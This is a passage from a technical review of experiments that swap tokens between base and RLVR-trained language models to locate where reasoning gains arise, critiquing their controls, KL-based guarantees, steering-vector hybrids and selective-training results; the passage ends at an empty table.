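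The football problem shows both useful and useless planning words. One team's second-half score depends on the other's, and the base model misread which number to multiply. With takeovers, the mixed answer has "Let me double-check that" at that clause and goes on to the correct total of 16. More checks follow, with "Wait" and "check" repeated, and each gives 16 again. The program also counts the words in these later checks as planning, although the answer was already right.

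Other studies also find that such words are a poor guide to which tokens matter. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines planning tokens by their function in the solution. Most planning tokens are among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens are planning tokens. *STRIDE* (2026) compares correct and wrong answers and finds that the high-entropy words they share, many of which express transition, checking or doubt, are about equally frequent in both. Among the most frequent reasoning words, correct answers have more words related to derivation and checking, and wrong answers have more that express uncertainty.

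For models that differ only by RLVR, the evidence on word types is less precise because it comes from word clouds, which show more frequent words in larger type. Huan and colleagues find that reinforcement learning mainly changed the ranks of logical words such as "But" and "So", while supervised fine-tuning also changed the ranks of many words unrelated to the task. In *Sparse but Critical*, the tokens at high-divergence positions include reasoning words, but also common function words and fragments of equations. Numbers and operators are more typical of positions where the two models agree.

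"The" is one of the most frequent words at high-divergence positions, but at most of its occurrences the two models hardly differ. After "the sum of", for instance, both models may rank "the" highest. After "First, find", one may rank "the" highest, which leads to a direct calculation, and the other "a", as in "a pattern". These two cases look the same in a list of words, because the difference is in what each model would write next.

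## Which results follow from the design, and which need better controls?

Some takeover results would be the same for any two models that share a tokenizer, even if neither had learned to reason. The clearest example is the main intervention experiment by Akgül and colleagues, whose design guarantees that the base model will match the trained model's accuracy exactly. They report this match on MATH-500 in all four of their model pairs after changing 1% to 4% of the base model's tokens, and conclude that those tokens account for the trained model's whole advantage.

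### Why the match is exact

Decoding is greedy in this experiment, and the trained model's top token goes in wherever it differs from the base model's. Compare the mixed answer with the one the trained model would write alone:

1. Both answers start from the same question, so the text so far is the same.
2. If the two models' top tokens agree, the base model writes what the trained model would have written.
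3. If they differ, the trained model's top token goes in.
4. Either way, the next token is the trained model's top token. The text so far is still the same, so the argument repeats at the next position until the answer ends.

The mixed answer is therefore identical to the trained model's own answer and gets the same score. This would be true even if the base model wrote only random words, although nearly every token would then need replacing. A reverse run would also reproduce the base model's accuracy exactly.

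Akgül and colleagues say they replaced tokens at positions where the new token was among the base model's top five. If they replaced only those, the argument would fail at a few positions, about one token in 800 for Qwen2.5-7B with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which is enough to change some answers. The exact match in every pair suggests that they replaced the other tokens too.

### What the same study does measure

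The number of replacements is informative because the design doesn't fix it, and two unrelated models would differ far more often. Finding out how many of the replacements matter would require runs that leave some of them out.

The published replacement rates may also be slightly off. Akgül and colleagues write that the share of replaced tokens equals the share of positions where the models' top tokens differed in their earlier count. But that count used the base model's answers, while the intervention run produces the trained model's answer, and the two shares needn't be equal on different texts.

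One control inserted a random alternative from the base model's 20 most likely tokens instead of the trained model's token. Accuracy was no better than the base model's, and often worse. This counts against the idea that any disturbance helps, for example by keeping the base model out of a repetition loop.

The comparison with random tokens is weaker evidence that the trained model's choices are good, because most of the random tokens are probably bad. The trained model's token is usually the base model's second choice. If each of the 19 alternatives is equally likely to be drawn, the second choice comes up about once in 19 draws. In an answer with ten random replacements, about nine would rank third or lower, and some would be tokens the base model almost never writes.

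A more informative run would always insert the base model's second choice. This matches the trained model's token at most of these positions, so the run would show how much of the gain comes from choosing where to replace the base model's first choice, without using the trained model to choose the replacement.

The third condition is the most useful. It uses the trained model's top token wherever the base model's entropy exceeds 1.2, which is between the entropy of an even split among three tokens and among four. Elsewhere it keeps the base model's token, even if the two models disagree. This threshold is high enough to skip many positions where two tokens are nearly tied. Accuracy still matched the trained model's for Qwen2.5-7B with SimpleRL, came close with Open-Reasoner-Zero, and rose substantially for the other two pairs. The takeover rate was between 1.2% and 8.3%, including takeovers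 that changed nothing because both models had the same top token.

The identity may explain part of this result too. If every disagreement in an answer falls above the entropy threshold, the run again copies the trained model's answer word for word. Akgül and colleagues don't report how often that happened. They could easily have added a count of the interesting cases, which are answers that differ from the trained model's and are still right.

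### The guarantee for sampled answers

Most takeover studies sample tokens, so the mixed answer is no longer a copy of the intervening model's answer. *Sparse but Critical* proves a weaker guarantee, which limits how far the mixed run's distribution over whole answers can be from the intervening model's.

Suppose the rule triggers a takeover wherever the KL divergence from the primary to the intervening model exceeds a threshold ε. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between two such probabilities is a sum over tokens:

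log [P_mix(answer) / P_int(answer)] = Σ log [p_mix(token) / p_int(token)]

Averaging both sides over answers from the mixed run gives the KL divergence between the two distributions of whole answers. It equals the expected sum of the next-token divergences along the way. At a takeover, the mixed run uses the intervening model's own distribution, so that term is zero. Everywhere else the term is at most ε, because a larger value would have triggered a takeover. If N is the number of tokens that the primary model writes, then

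KL(P_mix ‖ P_int) ≤ ε × E[N]

With ε = 0, the intervening model samples the token at every position where the two models' distributions differ, so the mixed run has exactly the intervening model's distribution. This is the sampling version of the greedy identity. Lowering the threshold far enough must therefore bring the mixed run to the intervening model's accuracy, for any pair of models.

At practical thresholds, however, the guarantee is very loose. For an answer of 1,000 tokens with 75 takeovers and ε = 0.03, the limit on the KL divergence is 0.03 × 925, or about 28. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with a KL divergence of D can differ by at most √(D/2) in the probability of any event, including a correct answer. Here that gives 3.7, or 370 percentage points. Since two probabilities can never differ by more than 100 percentage points, the guarantee puts no useful limit on the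 difference in accuracy.

The true divergence is probably much smaller than the limit, since the two models nearly agree at most untouched positions. The team show that the total divergence equals E[N] times the average divergence at those positions. If that average were 0.0001, the total would be 0.09 and the accuracies could differ by at most 22 points. Guaranteeing a difference of less than 5 points would require an average of about 0.000005.

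The actual runs used Jensen–Shannon divergence, for which the guarantee is even weaker. The guarantee requires a threshold on a skewed version of the measure, whose weights depend on how likely each process was to have produced the text so far, but the runs used the ordinary version. Jensen–Shannon divergence also never exceeds 0.69, and a limit of 0.03 per token adds up to more than that once an answer has more than 23 untouched tokens, so the limit then guarantees nothing.

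The design determines where the curve ends if the threshold goes to zero, but it doesn't guarantee that 38 changed tokens per answer are enough, so the sampled results are not merely true by construction.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues sampled from the base model wherever the two models' top tokens agreed. The resulting answers opened in about three times as many different ways as the trained model's, so the 90.5% recovery came from answers that differ from the trained model's own. With greedy decoding throughout, their rule would have copied the trained model's answers, and the recovery would have followed from the design.

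### What a cap adds

Capping the number of takeovers makes the result more informative, because the proof no longer covers the whole answer. After the last permitted takeover, the primary model writes every token, even where the divergence is above ε, so those terms have no limit and the rest of the answer need not stay close to the intervening model's. If accuracy stays high anyway, the primary model has made use of the earlier changes by itself.

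A cap on takeovers only affects answers that reach it. With a cap of 100, an answer with 60 trigger positions still gets all 60 takeovers. Results at high caps may come mostly from such answers, so results at low caps are better evidence. Researchers could show how much the cap mattered by reporting the share of answers that reached it and how much text the primary model wrote afterwards. *Sparse but Critical* gives only averages per answer.

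### Random positions and long openings

To check that Qwen3-8B doesn't simply help wherever it writes, Shen and colleagues ran their two controls, random positions and the opening only, at several rates. The table shows average pass@1 and pass@8:

| Share written by Qwen3-8B | Random positions | Share of pass@1 gap to Qwen3-8B closed at random | Opening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.7% / 42.0% | 7% | 20.9% / 44.1% |
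| 15% | 20.1% / 46.0% | 11% | 20.9% / 49.9% |
| 20% | 21.4% / 50.0% | 13% | 23.3% / 53.4% |
| 25% | 26.4% / 55.2% | 21% | 25.7% / 58.4% |

With only 4% of the tokens, takeovers guided by cross-entropy still do better than every row of the table (29.1% and 61.4%).

The choice of positions therefore matters, but the comparison exaggerates how much. Most random takeovers fall where both models would have written the same token, so they change nothing. Suppose the two models would write different tokens at 8% of positions. Random takeovers at 25% of positions would then change only 2% of the tokens. If guided takeovers happen at 4% of positions and three quarters of them change the token, the guided run changes 3%. The random run would have about six times as many takeovers but change fewer tokens.

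The third column fits this explanation. Random takeovers at a tenth of the positions close 7% of the gap, and those at a quarter of the positions close 21%. This is roughly what one would expect if random takeovers include a proportional share of the positions that matter.

*Sparse but Critical* includes a random control for DAPO on AIME 2024, with the same problem. Accuracy rises slowly as random takeovers accumulate, but the count includes those that change nothing. After DAPO, fewer than 17% of positions show a noticeable difference between the models. Of 410 random takeovers, about 70 at most would land on such positions, whereas the 410 takeovers in the guided run changed 280 tokens. (The 17% comes from the trained model's own answers, so it is only a rough guide to mixed text.)

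A fairer control would choose positions at random from those where the models would write different tokens, and would change as many tokens as the guided run. If it did as well as the guided run, choosing positions by the size of the disagreement would be no better than picking any positions where the models disagree. Neither study reports such a control.

Another problem is that the opening-only runs don't have the takeover rates they seem to have in the table. Their percentages are relative to the length of the answer Qwen3-8B would have written alone, rather than the length of the mixed answer. If Qwen3-8B's own answer would have 4,000 tokens, a 25% opening has 1,000. If the base model then finishes in 500 more, Qwen3-8B has written two thirds of the mixed answer. If the base model runs on to the limit of 16,384 tokens, Qwen3-8B's share is 6%.

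The later takeovers probably contribute a good deal to the performance of guided takeovers, which continue to the end of the answer. When Qwen3-8B writes the whole opening, it also makes every choice at the early disagreements, yet this control does worse than guided takeovers. It should have done very well if those few early decisions determined the rest of the answer. Shen and colleagues read the result differently, as showing that most early tokens don't matter and that only the early disagreements determine what follows.

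The result may also be poor because a 0.6B model is worse at continuing a long opening in a style it would never have used than at continuing text it mostly wrote itself. Guided takeovers that stop at the same point in the answer would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Is the trained model's choice better, or is it enough not to sample?

Zhang and colleagues have the most useful control in these studies. When their rule triggers, two things change at once. The trained model chooses the token, and it takes its most likely token instead of sampling. At a temperature of 0.6, the base model sometimes samples a poor token, particularly where it is uncertain. Taking the most likely token avoids this, whichever model it comes from.

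To separate the two effects, they kept the opening word "Alright" and the same rule, but wrote the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagreed:

| Run on 120 AIME problems | Pass@1 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% | – |
| "Alright", then base model alone | 13.23% | 35% |
| "Alright", then base model's top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| Trained model's top token at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% |
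| Trained model alone | 19.32% | – |

Of the 5.2 points gained after the opening, about 1.5 come from not sampling and 3.7 from the trained model's choices. So the trained model's tokens do matter, but about half of the total gain is available without any of them except "Alright". (The trained model still has to run, because the rule needs to know where the two models disagree.)

Greedy decoding alone also scored higher than sampling on the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025. The base model solved nine (15%) when it always took its top token, and averaged about 11% with sampling. Nine problems are too few to establish the size of this effect, and the two methods scored almost the same on MATH-500.

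This matters for any study that samples from one model but not from the other. *Sparse but Critical* samples from both at the same temperature, which avoids the problem.

Zhang and colleagues also tried inserting reflective words such as "Wait" by fixed rules, without using the trained model to decide where they go. The trained model writes these words 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. None of the rules reproduced the benefit of the later takeovers.

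### Does any foreign token derail an answer?

Reverse runs need their own controls. With SimpleRL on AIME 2024, 29 tokens from the base model were enough to lower the trained model's accuracy to the base model's level. The trained model's advantage may have come from its own choices at those points, but it could also be that repeatedly inserting another model's tokens disrupts reasoning, and that any 29 inserted tokens would have done similar damage.

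The KL argument works in both directions, so a reverse run must approach the base model as the threshold falls. Its low end point therefore doesn't show whether the run derailed. A score clearly below both models would suggest derailment. Two of the runs on AIME 2025 did end below the base model, but only by about one percentage point, which chance could explain. *Sparse but Critical* reports no random control for reverse runs.

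*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tests something close to the derailment explanation. The researchers used nine openly available reasoning models, with about 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and 600 competition problems that all nine had solved. They cut off each model's reasoning at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and disturbed the part they kept. The same model then continued from the disturbed text eight times.

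They tried seven disturbances:

- one reasoning step by a model without reasoning training
- a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far
- random characters scattered through the last step, until they made up a third of it
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong reasoning step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic

In most cases, the models still answered nearly every problem correctly in at least five of the eight continuations. Disturbances did more harm when they came early than when they came late, and they harmed small models more than large ones. Recovery took extra text, and some disturbances made the reasoning more than three times as long.

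If a paragraph from Wikipedia rarely stops a model from reaching the right answer, one odd token is unlikely to. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the derailment explanation. But a reverse run is harsher than these tests in several ways.

A reverse run disturbs the answer dozens of times, and it can also prevent the trained model from recovering. Von Recum and colleagues find that models often recover by writing short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". A trained model tends to write these and a base model doesn't, so takeovers in a reverse run are likely to happen there. The base model would then write something else just where the trained model was about to check its work.

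The paraphrase is the disturbance most like a reverse run, because it puts another model's wording throughout the text. It was also the only one that lowered accuracy without adding error or noise. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models wrote less after them. Changing the wording can evidently lower accuracy even if the mathematics stays the same, as the reverse runs in *Sparse but Critical* also suggest.

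The problems were also easier for these models than AIME problems are for Qwen2.5-32B with SimpleRL, which solves a quarter of them. A model that barely finds a solution is probably less able to recover. Most of the nine models had also learned to write long reasoning with many checks, whereas the SimpleRL answers are around 1,000 tokens long.

On a few problems in the forward runs, Huang and colleagues saw accuracy fall before it recovered, which looks like derailment. At low takeover rates, the harm from unfamiliar text may therefore hide part of the benefit.

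A proper control for reverse runs would keep the positions the same and change the source of the tokens. In one run, the base model writes them. In another, the trained model writes one of its own less likely tokens, chosen to be about as probable as the base model's token. If accuracy falls equally in both runs, the trained model is fragile at those positions. If accuracy falls much further with the base model's tokens, the base model's particular choices are causing the extra harm.

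### Formatting, stopping and loops

A takeover can turn a wrong answer into a right one without improving the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues grade the last boxed result in each answer, so a base model that boxes the right number, keeps writing and then boxes a wrong one gets no credit. A single end-of-answer token after the first box would fix that. Shen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if their program can't read the result, so fixing the format alone could also change the grade. *Sparse but Critical* links the late rise in divergence partly to formatting and stopping, so some takeovers probably fix these rather than the reasoning.

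The scores of the base models suggest that the effect can be large. Different studies, and sometimes the same study, report very different scores for what should be the same model:

| Base model | Test | Scores reported |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 51.4% (Akgül and colleagues), 71.1% (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 48.9% (Akgül and colleagues), 29.9% (Shen and colleagues, 100 problems) |
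| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500 | 29.8% and 23.3% (both Akgül and colleagues) |

The prompts, sampling settings and answer checks differ, and none of these changes what a model knows, but the two scores for Qwen3-4B are almost 20 points apart. Akgül and colleagues report a 23-point gain from training the same base model. Part of that gain may consist of learning to answer in the form that the prompt and checking program require.

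Trained models can have the same problem. In Akgül and colleagues' results, the General-Reasoner version of Qwen3-4B scores 49.1% on OlympiadBench but only 5.0% on the 2023 AMC problems, where its base model scores 21.6%. AMC problems are considerably easier than olympiad problems, so the 5.0% is almost certainly due to the test conditions.

In the AIME experiment by Zhang and colleagues, missing results can't explain most of the gain. About 12% of ordinary base-model answers contained no final result, and about 7% ended in repetition. If the answers without a result had been right as often as the others, the base model's pass@1 would have been about 11.4% instead of 10.0%, a difference of 1.4 points out of a gain of 9.3. The true figure is probably lower, because models more often fail to reach a result on hard problems. This rough estimate leaves out answers that boxed the right number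 first and a wrong one later.

Nothing similar is available for the Qwen3-0.6B runs, where the base model is weaker and the limit twice as high. In the football problem that Shen and colleagues use as an example, the base model does get into a loop, but stopping it earlier wouldn't have helped because none of the totals it gave was right. The takeovers changed both the reasoning and the form of the answer, which begins with the marker that opens Qwen3-8B's thinking section and ends with a separate write-up of the solution. One example can't show how much of the 39-point rise in average pass@1 came from each change.

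Researchers could check some of this without new runs. They could regrade the base model's saved answers using the first boxed result instead of the last, and report how many answers in each condition have no result, reach the length limit or end in a loop. Adding a few worked examples to the base model's prompt would remove much of the formatting problem before any takeovers begin.

### A better-controlled experiment

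Most of these problems have a known remedy, and one experiment could include nearly all of them. It would use two models of the same size that differ only by RLVR, because a larger intervening model brings knowledge of its own. Both models would sample with the same settings, without top-p truncation. The base model would get the prompt that gives it the best score on a separate set of problems. Each run would then change one thing:

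| Run | Who writes what at the selected positions | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forward, capped | Trained model samples a token | The effect to be explained |
| 2. Same positions | Base model's top token | The benefit of not sampling |
| 3. Same positions | Base model's second choice | The benefit of knowing where to depart from the first choice |
| 4. Random positions among those where the tokens would differ | Trained model samples a token | Whether the switching rule finds better positions than chance |
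| 5. Opening word, final result and end of answer only | Trained model samples a token | Formatting and stopping |
| 6. Reverse, capped | Base model samples a token | The loss to be explained |
| 7. Same positions as run 6 | Trained model's own less likely token | Fragility |

Once a takeover differs between runs, their texts diverge, so "same positions" can only mean positions selected by the same rule. The number of effective swaps needs to match between runs 1 and 4, and between runs 6 and 7. A second batch of answers from each model alone would show how much the scores vary by chance.

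Pass@1 should be the main measure, with confidence intervals computed by resampling problems rather than individual answers. Zhang and colleagues used 120 AIME problems with 16 answers each and found a 5.2-point effect, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 7.6. An experiment of that size could distinguish effects of three points or more from zero, but probably not the 1.5-point effect of not sampling.

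Judging by the paper's mixed run, seven such runs on four years of AIME problems would take a moderate amount of compute, roughly 210 GPU-hours for a pair of 4-billion-parameter models.

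## Do steering and selective training point to the same tokens?

In a takeover, a second model writes some of the tokens in a base model's answer. In steering and selective training, one model writes the whole answer. *Steering* adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's hidden states, which shifts what it writes next. *Selective training* trains a model on some tokens of its answers and ignores the rest or gives them less weight. Both kinds of experiment support the view that a small share of positions can account for much of an RLVR gain. Their results are less consistent about which positions those are, and in two training experiments, opposite choices of tokens gave similar improvements.

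### Steering the base model at a few positions

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid in which the base model writes every token, with help from steering vectors:

1. **Find the types of reasoning step.** The reasoning model answers about 12,000 questions, which gives 430,000 sentences. The researchers average its hidden states over each sentence and train a *sparse autoencoder* on the averages. This is a small network that has to rebuild its input from a few components. With only 5 to 15 components available, each comes to stand for a common type of sentence, such as "Problem Decomposition" or "Answer Declarations". (Another language model supplies the names.)
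2. **Train one steering vector for each type.** The base model reads other answers by the reasoning model. Wherever it would have written a different token, the autoencoder assigns a type. Training then adjusts that type's vector so that adding it makes the reasoning model's token more likely. A small extra network learns how strongly to apply the vector.
3. **Write the answer.** Both models read the text so far. If their top tokens agree, that token goes in. If they differ, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's hidden state and picks a type, and the base model writes the next token with that type's vector added.

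In one example, the hybrid must find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| under a condition on a quadratic function. It first gets 1, writes that this looks too low, tries specific numbers and reaches the correct answer, 17. The base model alone gets the problem wrong.

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, reported recovery of up to 91% with about 12% of tokens steered. The revised version covers nine pairs, and the results depend heavily on how the reasoning model was trained. ORZ stands for Open-Reasoner-Zero, and the last column covers 1,000 further problems from the collection that MATH500 comes from:

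| Base model | Reasoning model | Tokens steered (MATH500) | Recovery, GSM8K | Recovery, MATH500 | Recovery, other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ (RLVR) | 5.9% | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ (RLVR) | 4.9% | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ (RLVR) | 5.9% | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ (RLVR) | 12.2% | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1 student (distilled) | 12.0% | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
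| Llama-3.1-8B | R1 student (distilled) | 12.5% | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1 student (distilled) | 12.9% | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1 student (distilled) | 23.4% | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B (both) | 22.7% | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

The RLVR pairs average 76%. The paper gives 11% for distillation, which matches the table only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled pairs average 8.5%. QwQ-32B is hard to classify because it was trained on worked examples first and then with RLVR. An earlier abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* counted five RL-trained models and none with mixed training. If QwQ-32B was the fifth, moving it back to the RLVR group would lower that group's average to 65%.

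The clearest comparison is between the two Qwen2.5-32B pairs trained by a single method, because they share a base model and their reasoning models score almost the same on MATH500 (95.8% for ORZ and 97.5% for the model distilled from R1). Steering with the ORZ vectors raised the base model's score from 61% to 81.8%. Steering with the distilled model's vectors raised it only to 66.4%, despite steering almost twice as many tokens. This fits the finding that distillation changes next-token predictions at more positions, since a handful of vectors may be too few to reproduce so many differences. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the way they trained the vectors could also explain the weaker result.

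Part of the RLVR recovery may have little to do with reasoning, because the base model gets only the bare question while the reasoning model is also told to think step by step. Qwen2.5-32B scores 69.5% on GSM8K with the bare question and 95.5% with steering. Akgül and colleagues measured 83.6% for the same base model under their own test conditions, so about half of the 26-point gain may be available without a reasoning model.

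The controls show that the gains depend on which vector is used and where it is applied. For the 1.5B and 32B ORZ pairs, the full method recovers about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500 combined. Choosing the type at random lowers this to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length makes the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions recovers −8% of the gap for the 1.5B pair and 28% for the 32B pair.

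### What the reasoning model still supplies

In the hybrid, the reasoning model runs at every position but generates none of the text. It shows where the two models disagree, and its hidden states determine which vector to apply. The network that sets the steering strength also learned from the reasoning model's tokens.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that such sparse steering can't carry enough information to dictate an answer, but a rough count suggests that it could. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, 12% of them are steered, and there are 15 types of steering. The pattern of steered positions could carry about 530 bits, and the choice of types another 470. A whole number from 0 to 999 needs only 10 bits. The reasoning model is still unlikely to pass on the answer this way, because each vector was trained for its general effect over many different problems, and the base model has no way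 to decode a hidden message.

More importantly, the hybrid is close to a forward takeover that uses the top-token test. Its vectors were trained to make the base model write the reasoning model's next token, and it uses greedy decoding. If steering always succeeded, the hybrid would copy the reasoning model's greedy answer to the same prompt word for word, as in the oracle test by Akgül and colleagues. The 76% therefore partly measures how well 5 to 15 vectors can stand in for the missing tokens. Counting how often the steered token matched the reasoning model's would show how much of the recovery comes from copying.

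The types of step at the steered positions don't fit the claim that the important tokens are mainly about planning. With ORZ-32B on MATH500, 37% of steered positions were in "Performing Calculations", the most frequent type. With ORZ-0.5B, 36% were in "Algebraic Manipulation Steps" and 28% in "Answer Declarations". These labels describe whole sentences, so a steered token in a calculation could still be the word that introduces it. The large share of answer declarations suggests that some of the smallest model's recovery comes from stating a result in the expected form.

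### A signal the base model doesn't act on

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) used steering to study *backtracking*, in which a reasoning model stops to reconsider an earlier step, often after writing "Wait". They had GPT-4o mark the backtracking sentences in answers by DeepSeek-R1 and ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B over the same text. They then averaged Llama's hidden states over a five-token window starting 12 tokens before each backtracking sentence, and subtracted the average elsewhere.

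They added the resulting vector to the hidden states of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the distilled version of the same model, which then wrote words like "Wait" and "But" much more often. The vector did not make the base model backtrack. A vector computed from the distilled model's own hidden states pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means an identical direction) and didn't make the base model backtrack either.

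The vector doesn't work simply by raising the probability of "Wait" directly, and random noise had only a small effect. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that comes before backtracking, and that the distilled model has learned to backtrack in response to it. They don't know what it is, and their test of whether it was uncertainty gave no clear result.

The nine-pair study includes the same two models, and steering recovered essentially nothing for that pair. Yet when Shen and colleagues let this distilled model write about 20% of the tokens, the base model closed 84% of the gap on pass@1. The tests differ, but the contrast suggests that a base model can make good use of a "Wait" written by another model even if steering doesn't get it to write one.

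The window also shows a limit of looking only at tokens. A takeover rule would pick out "Wait", because the two models' predictions differ there. But the signal that Ward and colleagues used was already in the hidden states 8 to 12 tokens earlier, where the two models might write the same words.

### Training on the highest-entropy fifth

Selective training tests which tokens a model needs to learn from. Wang and colleagues trained each of three Qwen3 base models twice with DAPO, once using every token and once using only the 20% of tokens in each batch with the highest entropy. In the second run, the remaining tokens stayed in the text, but the model did not learn from them directly.

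| Base model | Tokens used | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | all | 33.3% | 25.4% | 53.7% | 4,022 |
| Qwen3-8B | top 20% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 54.2% | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | all | 45.2% | 38.1% | 61.4% | 4,752 |
| Qwen3-14B | top 20% | 50.4% | 42.9% | 64.4% | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | all | 55.8% | 45.6% | 66.6% | 5,849 |
| Qwen3-32B | top 20% | 63.5% | 56.7% | 70.7% | 7,227 |

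Training on only a selected 20% of the tokens did not harm Qwen3-8B and improved the larger models. Training on only the remaining 80% made Qwen3-8B clearly worse. Qwen3-8B did about equally well with 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens selected, while the larger models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%. The advantage also extended to programming problems, although the training data was mostly mathematics.

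Training hardly pushes tokens that are already likely (the 1 − p rule again), so it isn't surprising that most tokens can be left out. In one DAPO training step that Huang and colleagues examined, 59% of tokens had a probability of at least 0.98 and 3% had a probability below 0.02. If the advantages in both groups are the same size on average, the 3% receive at least 2.6 times as much total push as the 59%.

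*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) gives a related theoretical reason. If nearly every answer has the same token at some point, that token can't explain why some answers are right and others wrong. More exactly, the information a token carries about the reward can't exceed the entropy at its position. This limit applies on average, so a rare token at a confident position can still determine whether an individual answer is right.

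Neither argument explains why the larger models improved. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning only from high-entropy tokens preserves more variety during training, so the model tries more approaches. The entropy measurements support this, since runs with 10%, 50% or all of the tokens had lower overall entropy than the run with 20%. Answers also became longer, by 61% for the 14B model.

The gain may therefore come from the effect on variety rather than from these tokens mattering most in an answer. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) also finds that token-selection methods tend to work better when they control the growth of entropy better. In its experiments, rewards collapsed as entropy rose.

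The training result also can't show which tokens account for the trained model's gain. All positions share the same weights, so training only on high-entropy tokens may change the model's predictions at low-entropy ones too. A takeover run on Wang and colleagues' models would show whether it does.

### Fifty problems and a small adapter

Akgül and colleagues tried to get the RLVR gain without the usual training loop. They first tested how large a change to the model is needed. They froze the base model and added an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights in its attention layers, equal to 0.27% to 0.49% of the model's size. They trained the adapter by distillation from the RLVR-trained model's token probabilities on 100 problems. In all four pairs, the base model with the adapter matched the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K.

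They conclude that a tiny adapter captures the whole change in the model's predictions, but the results only support the claim that it captures enough to get the same scores on two tests. The adapter has 21 million parameters (0.3% of 7 billion), which isn't tiny in absolute terms.

Their training method, ReasonMaxxer, doesn't need an RLVR-trained model. The base model writes 20 answers to each of 150 problems, and the method keeps 50 problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. At positions where the base model's entropy exceeds a threshold, training raises the probability of tokens from right answers and lowers that of tokens from wrong ones. At all other positions, it keeps the predictions close to the base model's. ReasonMaxxer is the closest counterpart to a takeover run among these training methods because it is designed to confine the change to the selected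 positions.

The scores below are averages over six mathematics tests. The costs of the RLVR models are partly estimates:

| Base model | Base alone | SimpleRL | Open-Reasoner-Zero | ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2% | 28.7% ($200) | 24.6% ($1,200) | 28.2% ($4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 41.0% ($600) | 48.5% ($6,300) | 47.2% ($5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3% | 40.9% ($5,737) | 43.6% ($103,000) | 44.0% ($25) |

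Getting gains of this size for a few dollars is impressive, but the comparison with RLVR is doubtful, especially for the largest model. Akgül and colleagues measure 6.7% for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B on AIME 2024, whereas Huang and colleagues measure 46.15%. SimpleRL-32B also scores 6.7% in Akgül and colleagues' tests but 25.52% in *Sparse but Critical*. ReasonMaxxer's 11.7% is above both 6.7% scores but far below the other two. The test conditions evidently lower the RLVR models' scores, so the 32B row doesn't show that ReasonMaxxer matches them.

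The Qwen3-4B result has a similar problem. ReasonMaxxer averages 47.6% across the six tests, and General-Reasoner, the RLVR model, averages 40.6%. That lead depends on the two competition tests, where General-Reasoner scores below its own base model. On the other four tests, General-Reasoner averages 59.2% and ReasonMaxxer averages 57.2%.

Akgül and colleagues call ReasonMaxxer RL-free, but its update at the selected positions is much like RLVR's and uses the same advantage, calculated from the same kind of right-or-wrong reward. It differs in learning from one fixed batch of answers, while RLVR keeps generating new ones as the model changes. The results therefore suggest that much of the gain on these tests doesn't require repeated exploration.

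When Akgül and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B only on right answers, its MATH-500 score rose from 29.8% to 39.8%. When they also included wrong answers, it rose to 50.2%, so about half of the gain came from learning what to avoid. A forward takeover doesn't separate learning what to choose from learning what to avoid, because inserting a better token also removes a worse one.

The threshold didn't need to be exact. The best score came when 5.2% of tokens exceeded it, with a second peak at 2.6%. Akgül and colleagues see this as a sign that entropy reliably finds the right positions, but it could also mean that the exact choice of positions matters little. Training on the same number of random positions would distinguish these explanations, but the main ablations vary only the threshold and the use of wrong answers.

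### Opposite emphases, similar gains

If a few tokens are responsible for the gain, giving them more weight in training should help, and giving them less should hurt. The Qwen Pilot Team tested this in *Sparse but Critical* by multiplying each token's advantage by a weight:

w = 1 + s · (σ(α · KL) − ½)

KL is an estimate of how much the prediction at that token has changed since the previous update, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. A token whose prediction hasn't changed therefore has a weight of 1. When s is positive, a positive α gives changed tokens more weight, up to 1 + s/2, and a negative α gives them less, down to 1 − s/2. The team call these settings "high-KL boost" and "low-KL boost", though the second works by lowering the weight of changed tokens.

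They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each setting:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
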